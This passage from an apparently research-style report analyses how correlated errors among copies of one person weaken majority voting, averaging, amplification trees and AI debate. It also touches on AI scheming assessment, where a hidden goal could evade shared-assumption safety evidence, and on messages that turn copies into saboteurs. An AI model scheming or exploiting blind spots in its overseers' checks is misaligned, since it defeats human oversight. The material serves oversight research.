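The same example shows how much Hugh learns when a copy agrees with him on a yes-or-no question. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.73, and both are wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13. If he is equally accurate on true and false claims, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.73 / 0.13, or about 5.6, compared with 16 for two independent people who are each right 80% of the time. When the copies agree, their answer is 85% likely to be right, up from 80% for one copy alone.

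We can also express this dependence as a correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always coincide. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives it from two averages: the average of q over all questions, and the average of q². For Hugh these are 0.80 and 0.73. The correlation is

ρ = (0.73 − 0.80²) / (0.80 × 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.16 ≈ 0.56

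The errors of Hugh's copies are correlated because he finds some questions much harder than others, and his copies all find the same ones hard. The correlation would be zero if he were equally accurate on every question, even if he were often wrong.

A 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong gives exactly the same figures. In it, voters sometimes copy an opinion leader and otherwise judge for themselves. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if everyone is equally accurate and each voter copies the leader with probability π, the correlation between two votes is π². If accuracy is 80% and π is 0.75, the voters are right 95% of the time when the leader is right and 20% of the time when the leader is wrong. Hugh's copies therefore vote exactly as if each of them followed a shared leader three-quarters of the time, although they have no leader and never communicate.

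The copies' disagreements are informative too. When independent people are equally accurate, the chance that the majority is right depends only on that accuracy and the margin of the vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time, a majority of eight to six is right 84.5% of the time. The figure is the same for two advisers who agree, because the other twelve votes cancel. If three independent people with 80% accuracy split two to one, the majority answer is 80% likely to be right.

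If three of Hugh's copies split two to one, the majority answer is only 61% likely to be right. The copies seldom disagree on the easier questions, so a split suggests that the question is in their blind spot. With nine copies, a five-to-four majority is right only 22% of the time, so Hugh should go with the minority. If he followed the majority when the vote was nine to nothing or eight to one, and the minority otherwise, he would be right 85% of the time, compared with 80.4% for an ordinary majority vote.

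He could do this only if he knew roughly how his accuracy varied, and it would work only because his copies disagree more in the blind spot than elsewhere. If he were right 95% of the time on five-sixths of questions and 5% of the time on the rest, his copies would agree just as often in the blind spot as elsewhere. A five-to-four majority would then be as reliable as one copy, and even unanimity among a thousand copies would leave a one-in-six chance of error. In general, a blind spot is worse when the copies agree on the wrong answer than when they waver, because the votes then give no warning of it.

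Correlated voters are also often unanimous, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. Nine independent people with 80% accuracy would all agree only 13% of the time, while nine of Hugh's copies would all agree 53% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit" and treat it as evidence of dependence once they have ruled out other explanations, such as easy questions. They also show that when twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time.

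A better rule for combining votes can't always overcome correlated errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) studies a model in which each voter's error depends on a hidden score that is partly shared and partly private, so questions vary smoothly in difficulty instead of falling into two groups. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible rule still errs about 12% of the time, even with infinitely many voters.

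### The effective number of votes

It would be convenient to summarize all this by saying that nine copies are worth some smaller number of independent people. A formula from survey statistics does so. If k voters have the same accuracy, and every pair has correlation ρ, their effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If one vote has variance v, the share of correct votes among k independent votes varies from question to question with variance v / k. If the votes have correlation ρ, the variance is v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. The formula k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) gives the number of independent votes that would have the same variance. It equals k when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1.

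As k grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. Hugh's copies have a ρ of 0.5625, so two are worth 1.28 votes, nine are worth 1.64, and no number of them is worth more than 1.78. Kohli (2026) used the formula in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* to estimate that nine language models were worth about two independent ones.

The effective number is a useful warning, but it doesn't determine the majority's accuracy. Suppose that in the opinion-leader model, voters who are right 80% of the time copy the leader 30% of the time. The correlation is then 0.09, so the effective number can't exceed about eleven. The majority of eleven independent voters with the same accuracy would be wrong a little over 1% of the time. But the voters in the model are each right 86% of the time when the leader is right and 56% when the leader is wrong. Both figures are above half, so the majority's accuracy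 approaches 100% as the group grows.

The formula measures how much the share of correct votes varies, but a majority vote depends only on whether that share stays above half. In this model, the harm from positive correlation disappears as the group grows, provided that voters usually vote correctly even when the leader is wrong. In Karge's results, the threshold for voters who are 80% accurate is π = 0.375, a correlation of about 0.14. Above it, the majority of a very large group is only as reliable as the leader. Hugh's copies have a correlation of 0.56, far above the threshold, and Hugh's own habits play the role of the leader.

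### Why correlation between pairs is not enough

A single correlation also leaves out how errors fall across three or more people. For three voters, a standard identity in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) leads to

majority accuracy = 1 − 3D + 2F

where D is the average share of questions on which a given pair is wrong, and F is the joint failure rate, the share on which all three are wrong. The majority is wrong whenever at least one pair is wrong. Adding up the three pairs counts each question that everyone gets wrong three times, so we have to take two of those counts away.

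Any three people who are each wrong on 20% of questions, with the same pairwise correlation as Hugh's copies, also have a D of 13%. Their joint failure rate F can be anywhere from 6% to 13%. It cannot be lower because Anna is wrong on only 20% of questions, so the 13% she shares with Ben and the 13% she shares with Carol must overlap by at least 6% of questions. The majority's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 73%, which is worse than one person alone, to 87%. Hugh's copies have an F of about 10%, which gives the 81.5% in the table.

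If the number of errors each pair shares is fixed, the majority is most accurate when F, the rate at which all three people are wrong together, is highest. The shared errors then fall on the same questions, and a majority that is already wrong loses nothing when the third person is wrong too. But someone who relies on at least one adviser raising the alarm would want F to be as low as possible. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate the majority is or how often everyone misses the problem.

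Zero correlation between every pair does not make the group independent. If three people are each wrong on 20% of questions, and their errors are uncorrelated in each pair, all three could be wrong on the same 4% of questions or on none. If their errors were fully independent, all three would be wrong on 0.8%.

Correlated voters can also do slightly better than independent ones. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carol are all wrong on the same 10% of questions, and each is also wrong on a separate 10% that the others get right. Each has an error rate of 20%, and the correlation between any two is 0.375. The majority is right on 90% of questions, compared with 89.6% for independent voters. The majority does better because no two of them are ever wrong together except on the questions all three get wrong. Copies of one person can't do this, because their slips are random and will sometimes coincide.

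Kaniovski (2009) proved in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* that, for juries of any size, there are patterns of voting in which the majority's accuracy does not depend on the pairwise correlation. He later calculated the best and worst majority accuracy that a given level of competence and correlation allows, work that Braha and de Aguiar (2026) summarize in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*.

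Under some further assumptions, the majority's accuracy always falls as the correlation rises, as one would expect. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) proves this for three voters whose shared accuracy varies across questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With Hugh's overall accuracy and correlation, a beta distribution would give three copies a majority accuracy of 81.2%, almost the same as the 81.5% we found with two sorts of question.

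Krishna Ladha took a different approach in 1992 and asked what correlations between pairs can guarantee, whatever else is true of the votes. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) state the theorem in *More, better or different?*. Let d be the amount by which the average number of correct votes exceeds half the group, and let σ² be the variance of that number, including the covariances between voters. The majority is then right with probability at least

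d² / (σ² + d²)

Positive correlation increases σ² and weakens the guarantee, while negative correlation strengthens it. If the average correlation shrinks to zero as the group grows, and the average voter stays clearly better than a coin toss, the guarantee approaches 100%. Condorcet's conclusion can therefore hold without complete independence, for example in a large population where people influence only a few neighbours and most pairs are nearly uncorrelated. Adding copies of Hugh doesn't shrink the average correlation to zero, because each new copy is as strongly correlated with the rest as the earlier ones were.

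The guarantee is often far below the majority's actual accuracy because it has to cover the worst case. For nine of Hugh's copies it is only 48%, although their majority is right 80.4% of the time. For a very large group whose members are each 80% accurate, it ensures that the majority is at least as accurate as one member only if the average correlation is below about 0.14. In the opinion-leader model, the majority of such a group is almost infallible below the same threshold.

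Arrhenius and Markström illustrate negative correlation with a jury in which exactly a bare majority of jurors, chosen at random each time, votes correctly. The jury is always right, although each juror is barely better than a coin toss. They write that Ladha's guarantee falls to zero in this case, but this appears to be a slip. The number of correct votes never changes, so σ² is zero and the guarantee is 100%.

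### Averaging numerical estimates

Most of the questions in Hugh's transit problem ask for a number, such as the cost of a tram line, and he would probably average the answers instead of taking a vote. A simple identity then describes what he gains:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − spread of the estimates

The spread is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean. The identity holds because each person's error is the error of the mean plus the distance of that person's estimate from the mean. When we square these errors and average them, the cross terms cancel because the distances from the mean add up to zero.

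Suppose the line will cost 1,000 million, and three copies of Hugh estimate 780, 800 and 820. Their mean is 800, which is 200 too low. The average squared error of the three estimates is about 40,267, and their spread, the average squared distance from their mean, is about 267. The squared error of the mean is the difference, 40,000, so averaging has barely helped. Now suppose three different advisers estimate 800, 820 and 1,200. Individually they are about as inaccurate as the copies, with an average squared error of about 37,467. But their spread is about 33,867, so their mean, 940, is only 60 too low, with a squared error of 3,600.

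The identity is true of any set of numbers, so it can't show that disagreement is good in itself. Hugh could increase the spread by inviting someone to guess wildly, but the average individual error would go up as well, and the mean could easily become less accurate. A new adviser with a different view helps only if they add more to the spread than to the average individual error.

For copies, we can separate the part of the error that averaging removes from the part that it leaves. Suppose that on a given question Hugh's estimates are off by b on average, and vary around that average with variance v. If k copies answer separately, the expected squared error of their mean is

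b² + v / k

More copies reduce only the second term. Asking nine copies removes eight-ninths of the error due to random variation and none of the error due to forgetting the water pipes. If the two terms are equally large across many questions, the correlation between copies' errors is 0.5 (assuming Hugh overestimates as much as he underestimates), and the number of effective estimates cannot exceed two. An unlimited supply of copies would then halve his average squared error, so his typical miss would shrink by less than a third.

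## How a shared blind spot passes through a tree of copies

Hugh's copies all answered the same question in the voting calculations, but in a tree they mostly answer different questions, and each answer becomes part of a larger one. The harm from a shared mistake therefore depends on where it enters the tree and what the copies above do with it.

Hugh habitually forgets the water pipes under the street. Suppose the tram line will cost 1,000 million, including 200 million to move the pipes.

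### Four places where the pipes can go missing

The 200 million can disappear when the copy in charge of construction splits up its question. It asks about track, stations, vehicles and the power supply, but not about what lies under the street. Hugh might be able to price the pipes if someone asked him. Every answer the copy gets may be correct, so nothing further down the tree will reveal the problem. Having three copies answer each sub-question would only confirm the prices of the items it asked about.

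Omissions are also hard to spot afterwards. *VerifyMAS* (2026) examines how well language models can work out what went wrong when a team of AI agents fails. The models generally detected explicit contradictions and clear departures from the task more easily, but all of them struggled to detect incomplete reasoning and neglected context.

Suppose the construction copy does ask what it will cost to prepare the street. The question reaches a leaf, a copy at the bottom of the tree that answers directly. The leaf prices the digging and resurfacing, forgets the pipes, and replies "60 million". If it had sent no reply, the copy above would have asked again, but 60 million looks like a complete answer.

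*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) reports this difference in a small experiment on value-added tax. Santos split the same work four ways, from one AI worker doing everything to five with narrow jobs. All four arrangements handled tool timeouts and outages. When Santos inserted one false record in the correct format, all four became less accurate, and the finely divided ones lost the most accuracy. The experiment used only 40 invented cases and one family of models, but the result makes sense because a worker with a narrow job has little to compare a false record with.

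A copy can also lose track of the pipes when it combines answers. For example, a leaf might report that a similar line elsewhere cost 800 million "excluding utilities". Like Hugh, every copy associates "utilities" with electricity bills, so the copy above the leaf would ignore the phrase and pass on 800 million.

Even without a misreading, findings tend to get lost on the way up. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 600 records of AI agents doing research. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it only 57% of the time. The paper uses this figure as the chance that a finding survives one summary, which is probably too pessimistic, because an agent may have good reason to ignore a search result. The paper's model also treats each loss as independent. Under that assumption, if three copies in separate branches discovered the pipes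 and each copy's finding had to survive two summaries, at least one would get through 69% of the time. But if Hugh thinks of pipes as a minor detail, his copies will leave them out of all three reports.

Finally, Hugh can ask another copy to check the estimate. The copy confirms every price in the list of works and approves the total, because it forgets the pipes too. People may also be too inclined to agree with what they are checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that such biases can produce systematic errors when people evaluate the work of AI systems.

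*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a similar choice between two checks. The first takes fewer resources but relies on the same tool as the original work, so it becomes unreliable when that tool is faulty. The second is an independent reviewer, which takes more resources but does not have this weakness. A copy of Hugh is like the first check.

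According to *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), errors become harder to detect as successive AI agents rework them, and the timing of a check matters more than the tools it uses. A copy has at least some chance of noticing that pipes are missing if it sees the full list of works, but almost none if it sees only "800 million".

### When shared failures help and when they hurt

Suppose an answer has nine parts, all of which must be right, and each part fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, all nine parts are right with probability 0.98⁹ = 83.4%, so the answer fails 16.6% of the time. If the parts always fail together, the answer fails only 2% of the time. Correlation helps here because one failed part is enough to make the answer wrong, so more failures at the same time make no difference.

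If two checkers each miss 2% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.04% of errors. If they always miss the same errors, both will miss 2%, which is fifty times as many.

A tree contains both arrangements. Suppose a worker answers each of the nine parts, and one or two checkers then redo it. Suppose also that any disagreement leads to the right answer, so a part fails only if everyone who worked on it failed. The table shows how often the whole answer fails.

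| How failures fall | No checker | One checker per part | Two checkers per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 16.6% | 0.36% | 0.007% |
| Everyone fails together | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Half the failures hit everyone at once, half are separate slips | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Each part has its own blind spot, which its worker and checkers share | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |

Without checkers, a group whose members fail together does much better than one whose members fail independently. Just one checker per part reverses this, because checking removes nearly all independent failures but none of the failures that worker and checker share.

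The bottom row combines the disadvantages of both arrangements, and a tree of copies may closely resemble it. Hugh's blind spot about pipes doesn't affect his estimate for vehicles, where he may have a different blind spot. Mistakes therefore accumulate across the parts much as they would among strangers. But a copy that checks the vehicle estimate answers the same question as the copy that made it, so it is likely to make the same mistakes.

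Hugh adds up most of the parts of his problem, so few of them have to be exactly right. Suppose nine items cost 100 million each, and his estimate of each is typically wrong by 20 million. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by 60 million. If every estimate is 20 million too high, or every estimate is 20 million too low, the total is wrong by 180 million.

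When Hugh compares two designs, a shared error may do no harm. If he underestimates every cost by a fifth, the cheaper design will still look cheaper. Forgetting the pipes does distort the comparison, because the city has to move them for a tram but can run buses over them.

### Letting three copies vote

In 2016 Christiano considered how to stop a large team of copies from becoming less reliable than one of its members. If each of a hundred copies fails once in a thousand times, and any failure spoils the result, the team fails nearly 10% of the time. By failure he mainly meant that a copy stops trying to help. In *universality and security amplification*, he gives the example that once in a million days he might feel an urge "to watch the world burn".

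Christiano's remedy, which he calls reliability amplification, replaces each decision by one copy with a decision by three. The three talk for a while, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random.

Let ε be the chance that a copy fails. The chance that two or more of the three fail is about 3ε², and the method cannot correct those cases. The chance that exactly one fails is about 3ε. If the group then chose among the three proposals at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, and the overall failure rate would be about ε, the same as for a single copy. To improve on that, the two good copies have to recognise a bad proposal more often than chance. If they always do, the failure rate falls to about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. If the bad proposal still wins one time in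 ten, the rate is about 0.3%.

Voting can make a large team more reliable than a single copy if ε, the probability that a copy fails, is small enough. Suppose each member of a hundred-copy team is replaced by three copies that fail independently and take a majority vote, and the voting itself never fails. The team then fails with probability of about 100 × 3ε² = 300ε², which is less than ε only if ε is below 1 in 300. If each copy fails 0.1% of the time, the team fails about 0.03% of the time, and Christiano hopes to repeat the process to lower the rate further. If each copy fails 1% of the time, the team fails about 3% of the time, and repeating the process raises the rate further.

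Christiano listed several of the method's assumptions. The good copies have to be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that pick different good answers can't settle on one, voting can't get the failure rate below 1%. On a long task the copies also need a shared plan, so that the others can carry on if one fails halfway. No copy can be much cleverer than the rest, or a bad one might outwit two good ones, but copies of Hugh easily meet this condition. The copies also have to spend some of their time arguing, which leaves less for the work.

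The method also assumes that failure is unlikely on every question, and a commenter on the proposal objected to that assumption. If a copy is very likely to fail on some questions, voting makes failure even more likely, as in the earlier model of varying accuracy. The commenter concluded that Christiano must have in mind failures that don't depend on the question, and wondered where they would come from.

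In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the language model Claude to read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and trace each failure to its origin. Claude judged that returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough to prevent the failure in 35 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements, but most of the failures seem not to have been slips of the kind that voting removes.

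### Making the questions smaller

Christiano's other proposal, security amplification, addresses inputs on which every copy fails. His example is a clever argument that persuades a person to sabotage the team, so if ten copies read it, all ten become saboteurs. *universality and security amplification* calls any series of messages with this effect an attack, and the aim is to build a team that is harder to attack than any of its members.

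The team keeps breaking a complicated question into simpler ones so that no single copy sees anything complicated enough to contain an attack. Often a copy gets only a pointer to part of the question and passes the pointer on without reading that part.

Christiano defined a question's complexity by how likely it is to be picked in an imagined random process. Half the time, the process picks a question and then takes a sub-question that might come up in answering it. If a question Q turns up with probability μ(Q), its complexity is −log μ(Q), so common questions are simple and rare ones are complex. He was sure that this definition would need improving, but it shows how splitting could work. "When did [a] happen?" might come up in answering whether [a] caused the Great Depression, whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu, or many other questions, so it is more common than any of them.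 If each question has 16 sub-questions, a given one comes up by this route with a thirty-second of its parent's probability (a half times a sixteenth). To be simpler than its parent, it must therefore leave out about five bits of information, enough to distinguish 32 possible parents.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would not contain an attack on a careful person, but he did not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders calculates that these limits correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. A copy that can read only a sentence at a time loses many of Hugh's abilities. Christiano accepts, for example, that nobody could translate a sentence by looking at the whole of it, and that the team might end up consulting a dictionary.

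This could protect Hugh from some misleading arguments, but it does little to help him notice the pipes. The question "What lies under [street]?" is short and harmless, but nobody asks it. Smaller pieces may even make the pipes easier to miss. A manhole cover in a photograph of the whole street might remind Hugh of them, but a copy that sees only one corner of the photograph may not see the cover.

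Critics of security amplification had a similar worry about attacks. In 2018 Christiano offered *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence against his approach, and gave $3,000 of it to the commenter eric_langlois, who argued that a useful team of this kind could probably run any computer program. Certain inputs might then make the team run a harmful program even if no copy saw anything harmful. Saunders added that copies who see less may find it harder to notice such inputs.

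The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the point more generally in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. If good people each carry out one small operation of a computer, and none understands the whole calculation, their goodness cannot influence what it does. Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole, but replied that harmful behaviour comes from particular pressures inside a system, which he hoped to avoid when combining the parts. He suggested settling the matter with experiments on simple tasks. He later concluded that his procedure for breaking up questions could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

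### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Hilton and Irving assume that people will make systematic errors and that nobody knows where. In their 2025 UK AISI post on systematic human errors, they propose a way to reach safe conclusions anyway, as long as the errors affect only a small fraction ε of questions.

Their proposal builds on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. The full argument may be a tree far too large for anyone to read, so Alice and Bob follow the branches they disagree about until they reach a leaf question that a person can answer. Irving explained in a separate comment that debate and amplification are both ways to avoid working through the entire tree. If people are systematically biased, the entire tree may be unsafe, and then even a perfect shortcut through it would be unsafe.

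Hilton and Irving's extra rule lets Bob mark up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever a person is asked a marked question in the debate, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. Suppose Alice claims that the tram line will cost less than 900 million, and her case depends on Hugh's answer that preparing the street will cost 60 million. Bob can mark questions about what lies under streets and change Hugh's answer to 260 million, so that Alice loses, which is the correct result.

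Bob's replacement doesn't have to be true, so Alice also loses with a true claim if it depends on a single answer that he can mark. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she wins only when her argument would survive errors in any fraction ε of the questions. An argument with nine essential parts is fragile in this sense, while one that reaches its conclusion by several separate routes may be robust.

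Bob also has to decide in advance which questions he would mark. Otherwise, he could change whichever answer turned out to matter. There are too many possible questions to list, so Hilton and Irving save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and restore him to the same state before each question. They ask Cliff whether he would mark it, and test him on a random sample of questions to make sure that he doesn't mark too many. The drawback is that Cliff needs to have thought about possible human errors throughout the tree before the debate begins.

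A more basic difficulty is that the fraction depends on which questions are counted. Hugh might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask him, but skilled debaters could steer towards strange questions, and he might be wrong about half of those that reach the leaves. Hilton and Irving acknowledge that, for this reason, a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make the result safe. They can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the leaves, but they would still have to assume that people are right about nearly all of them.

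Counting over a very broad range of questions causes the opposite problem. The questions that bear on one tram line are a tiny fraction of all the questions anyone might ask, so Bob could mark every one of them, and Alice could never prove anything about the line. A commenter made this objection with an example in which a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs ever stop running replaces the human, and Alice and Bob debate one program. Bob can mark every program relevant to that one, because they are such a small share of all programs.

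The same commenter asked how to choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of the questions. This would reveal some mistakes, but not those that the larger teams also make. The other was to raise ε until the method can no longer do useful work and then lower it a little, which its proposer admitted "isn't amazing".

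Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that robustness can make the second debater unnecessary. They prove that a single powerful but untrusted AI system can convince a person of the result of a large computation that consults human judgement, provided that changing a fraction ε of the human answers would not change the result. Here ε is a fraction of the questions in the computation itself, so there is no need to choose a range. The person only has to spot-check some of the answers. In one version, the number of answers to check is roughly proportional to 1/ε, regardless of the size of the computation. They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because some results depend on every answer.

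A spot-check compares an answer with what the human would say. It would catch an AI system that misreported Hugh's opinion about the street, but it would pass the answer "60 million" if Hugh himself would give it. The person is therefore safe from Hugh's blind spots only if those blind spots affect less than a fraction ε of the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing might help with Hugh, but asking several of his copies would leave his most consistent mistakes in place.

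Nobody yet knows how many real tasks are robust enough. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a related method on images of handwritten digits. The computation took a majority vote over partial views of each image. The researchers chose 50 images for which at least an eighth of the answers could be wrong without changing the result, and they note that other images or more complicated tasks may not be this robust.

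### Adding up answers that rest on one assumption

Shared errors can also mislead a copy that combines answers, even when each answer is reasonable. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which is about using AI systems to research whether the next one is safe. They imagine ten research papers that each give some evidence that the new system isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming looks small. If they all rely on the same assumption about how such systems behave, the chance is much higher, and a reader who doesn't realise this will be overconfident.

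Suppose, for illustration, that scheming and not scheming are equally likely to begin with, and that each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the system is not scheming and a 40% chance if it is. Ten favourable results then have a likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared assumption is false, in which case each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result even if the system is scheming. The likelihood ratio of the ten papers drops to 9.9, and the chance of scheming is about 9%. A thousand more papers with the same assumption would hardly change this, because the ratio can't go above ten.

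Bowkis and colleagues trace such connections to the weights and training data that the AI systems share, the people who review the research, and the methods and concepts that a whole field shares. Some connections are easy to find, such as two papers' use of the same technique, but others may be unknown. A group of papers can also depend on one another even if no two of them are correlated, as the three-voter examples showed. The pattern of connections can change abruptly if a new system gains an ability that many of the papers assumed it lacked.

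In debate, the pieces of an argument form a chain of deductions, so they are straightforward to recombine. Judging whether a system is safe means combining probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on how the pieces are connected. Bowkis and colleagues therefore doubt that existing methods will work.

Hugh has the same difficulty at the top of his tree. If ten copies each report that the project will "probably" stay within budget, he needs to know whether they all assumed that nothing expensive lies under the street. He could ask each copy to list its assumptions, which would reveal the ones it made knowingly, but a copy that never thought about pipes would not mention them.

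### Whether a different question avoids the blind spot

The best defense of the tree is that its copies are asked different questions, and a different question can avoid a blind spot, as it did for the driver who forgot about parking. If one of Hugh's copies looks up what similar lines cost in other cities, the figures will usually include the cost of moving pipes, because those cities had pipes too. Another copy, asked only what workers usually find when they dig up a street, might immediately mention water mains.

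The tree can produce such variation deliberately. Christiano suggests asking a person many variants of the same question, with the details changed at random. Suppose three in ten wordings mislead Hugh. If copies answer five randomly chosen wordings, the majority is wrong only 16% of the time. If he is instead wrong 80% of the time however the question is worded, the majority of five is wrong 94% of the time. Rewording therefore helps when the error depends on the wording, but not when Hugh has a false belief about the subject.

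Suppose the tree does find the missing cost, so Hugh has an itemised estimate of 800 million and a figure of 1,050 million from comparable projects. If he asks what explains the gap, he will probably discover the pipes. But he might split the difference, or decide that other cities waste money. Every copy that could overrule him would be tempted to do the same, so a bias towards his own lists could cancel the benefit of asking a better question.

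AI agents often fail at this point. Wang and colleagues report that in 72% of their failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and that in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all failed runs, but no response removed the error. They studied only failed runs, so they would have missed any run in which an agent noticed the contradiction and corrected the mistake.

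## Experiments in which one person answers the same question again

This report has so far used invented figures for Hugh, including the share of his errors that a copy would repeat. As a substitute for copying someone, psychologists can ask one person the same question twice and compare the average of the two answers with either answer alone. Averaging should help more when more of the error is random.

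### Asking again at once or three weeks later

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions over the internet. Every answer was a percentage, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. Vul and Pashler then asked 255 of them, without warning, for a second, different guess at each question. The other 173 guessed again three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone.

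In *Noise*, a book about inconsistent judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) cite Vul and Pashler's estimate that answering the same question again immediately helps about a tenth as much as getting another person's opinion. Waiting three weeks raised this to about a third.

In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven after publicly registering their plan. The table gives the average squared error of the guesses in both experiments.

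| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Share of error that repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, asked again at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 70% |
| Original, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 55% |
| Replication, asked again at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 80% |
| Replication, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 69% |

To get the last column, we split the error into a random part, which averaging removes, and a part that averaging leaves, as we did for Hugh's cost estimates. When the Leuven students guessed again immediately, the average squared error was 602 for a single guess and 541 for the average of two. Averaging two guesses removes half of the random part, so the random part was 122. The other 480, or 80%, would have remained however many guesses the students averaged. This is only a rough calculation, and the instruction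 to give a *different* second guess probably made the answers vary more.

The students' typical error shrank from about 24 percentage points to 23. Steegen and colleagues know of four earlier attempts to repeat the immediate version. Two found a clear gain, and two found gains small enough to be due to chance.

It is less certain that waiting helps. Averaging the Leuven students' two guesses reduced squared error, compared with the first guess alone, by 48 if they answered again at once and by 50 if they waited three weeks, which is practically the same. Compared with the second guess alone, the reductions were 73 and 121, a clear difference. In Vul and Pashler's data, waiting had a clear benefit only in the comparison with the first guess. Steegen and colleagues concluded that the question needed more research.

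### A million guesses in Dutch casinos

*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) reports a much larger test, based on all 1.2 million entries to a promotion by the chain Holland Casino. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. The visitors with the closest guesses shared €100,000. People could enter more than once, and about 60,000 did so each year.

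Some guesses were so high that the ordinary average in 2015 was about ten times the true number. Van Dolder and van den Assem therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale, which treats a guess of twice the true number and a guess of half of it as equally wrong.

Averaging ten guesses from one person was as accurate as averaging guesses from between 1.6 and 2.0 different people, depending on the year and on which players were counted. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of guesses from one person gave between 1.6 and 2.1 people.

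Even these figures slightly overstate the benefit of averaging one person's guesses. Players improved over the weeks, perhaps because they thought of better methods or talked to one another, so their later guesses contained new information. When van Dolder and van den Assem removed this effect by averaging each person's guesses in random order, an unlimited number of guesses from one person was only about as useful as single guesses from one and a half people.

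Waiting seemed to help here. Averaging two guesses that a player entered at the same time reduced the squared error by 16–18%, while averaging two made more than five weeks apart reduced it by about 30%. The correlation between a player's guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5, with most of the drop occurring within a few weeks. Players chose when to guess again, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. But van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that even with unlimited waiting between guesses, one person's guesses would still be worth slightly less than those of two people.

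### Which errors averaging removes

The ceiling is so low because a person's error has several parts, and guessing again reduces only one of them. Kahneman and colleagues divide the average squared error in a set of judgments as follows:

mean squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Bias is the error that remains when we average everyone's judgments. The other terms are kinds of "noise", meaning unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Level noise is variation in how high or low people's judgments are on average, such as the difference between harsh and lenient judges. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting personal reactions to particular cases. For example, two judges may be equally harsh overall, but one is tougher on repeat offenders and the other on white-collar criminals. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of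 the same case at different times. It can come from tiredness or mood, or have no obvious cause.

If Hugh is optimistic about costs in general, his optimism is part of level noise. If he forgets the water pipes but other engineers remember them, the error is part of stable pattern noise. If the whole profession forgets the pipes, the error is bias, and consulting another engineer won't help. Only an error that varies from one occasion to the next, such as a slip late in the afternoon, is occasion noise.

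The casino players answered only one question a year, so level noise and stable pattern noise look the same in their data. Van Dolder and van den Assem combine them into one variance, τ², and write μ for the bias and σ² for the variance from occasion to occasion. The expected squared error is then

- μ² + τ² + σ²/k for the average of k guesses by one person
- μ² + (τ² + σ²)/k for the average of one guess each from k people

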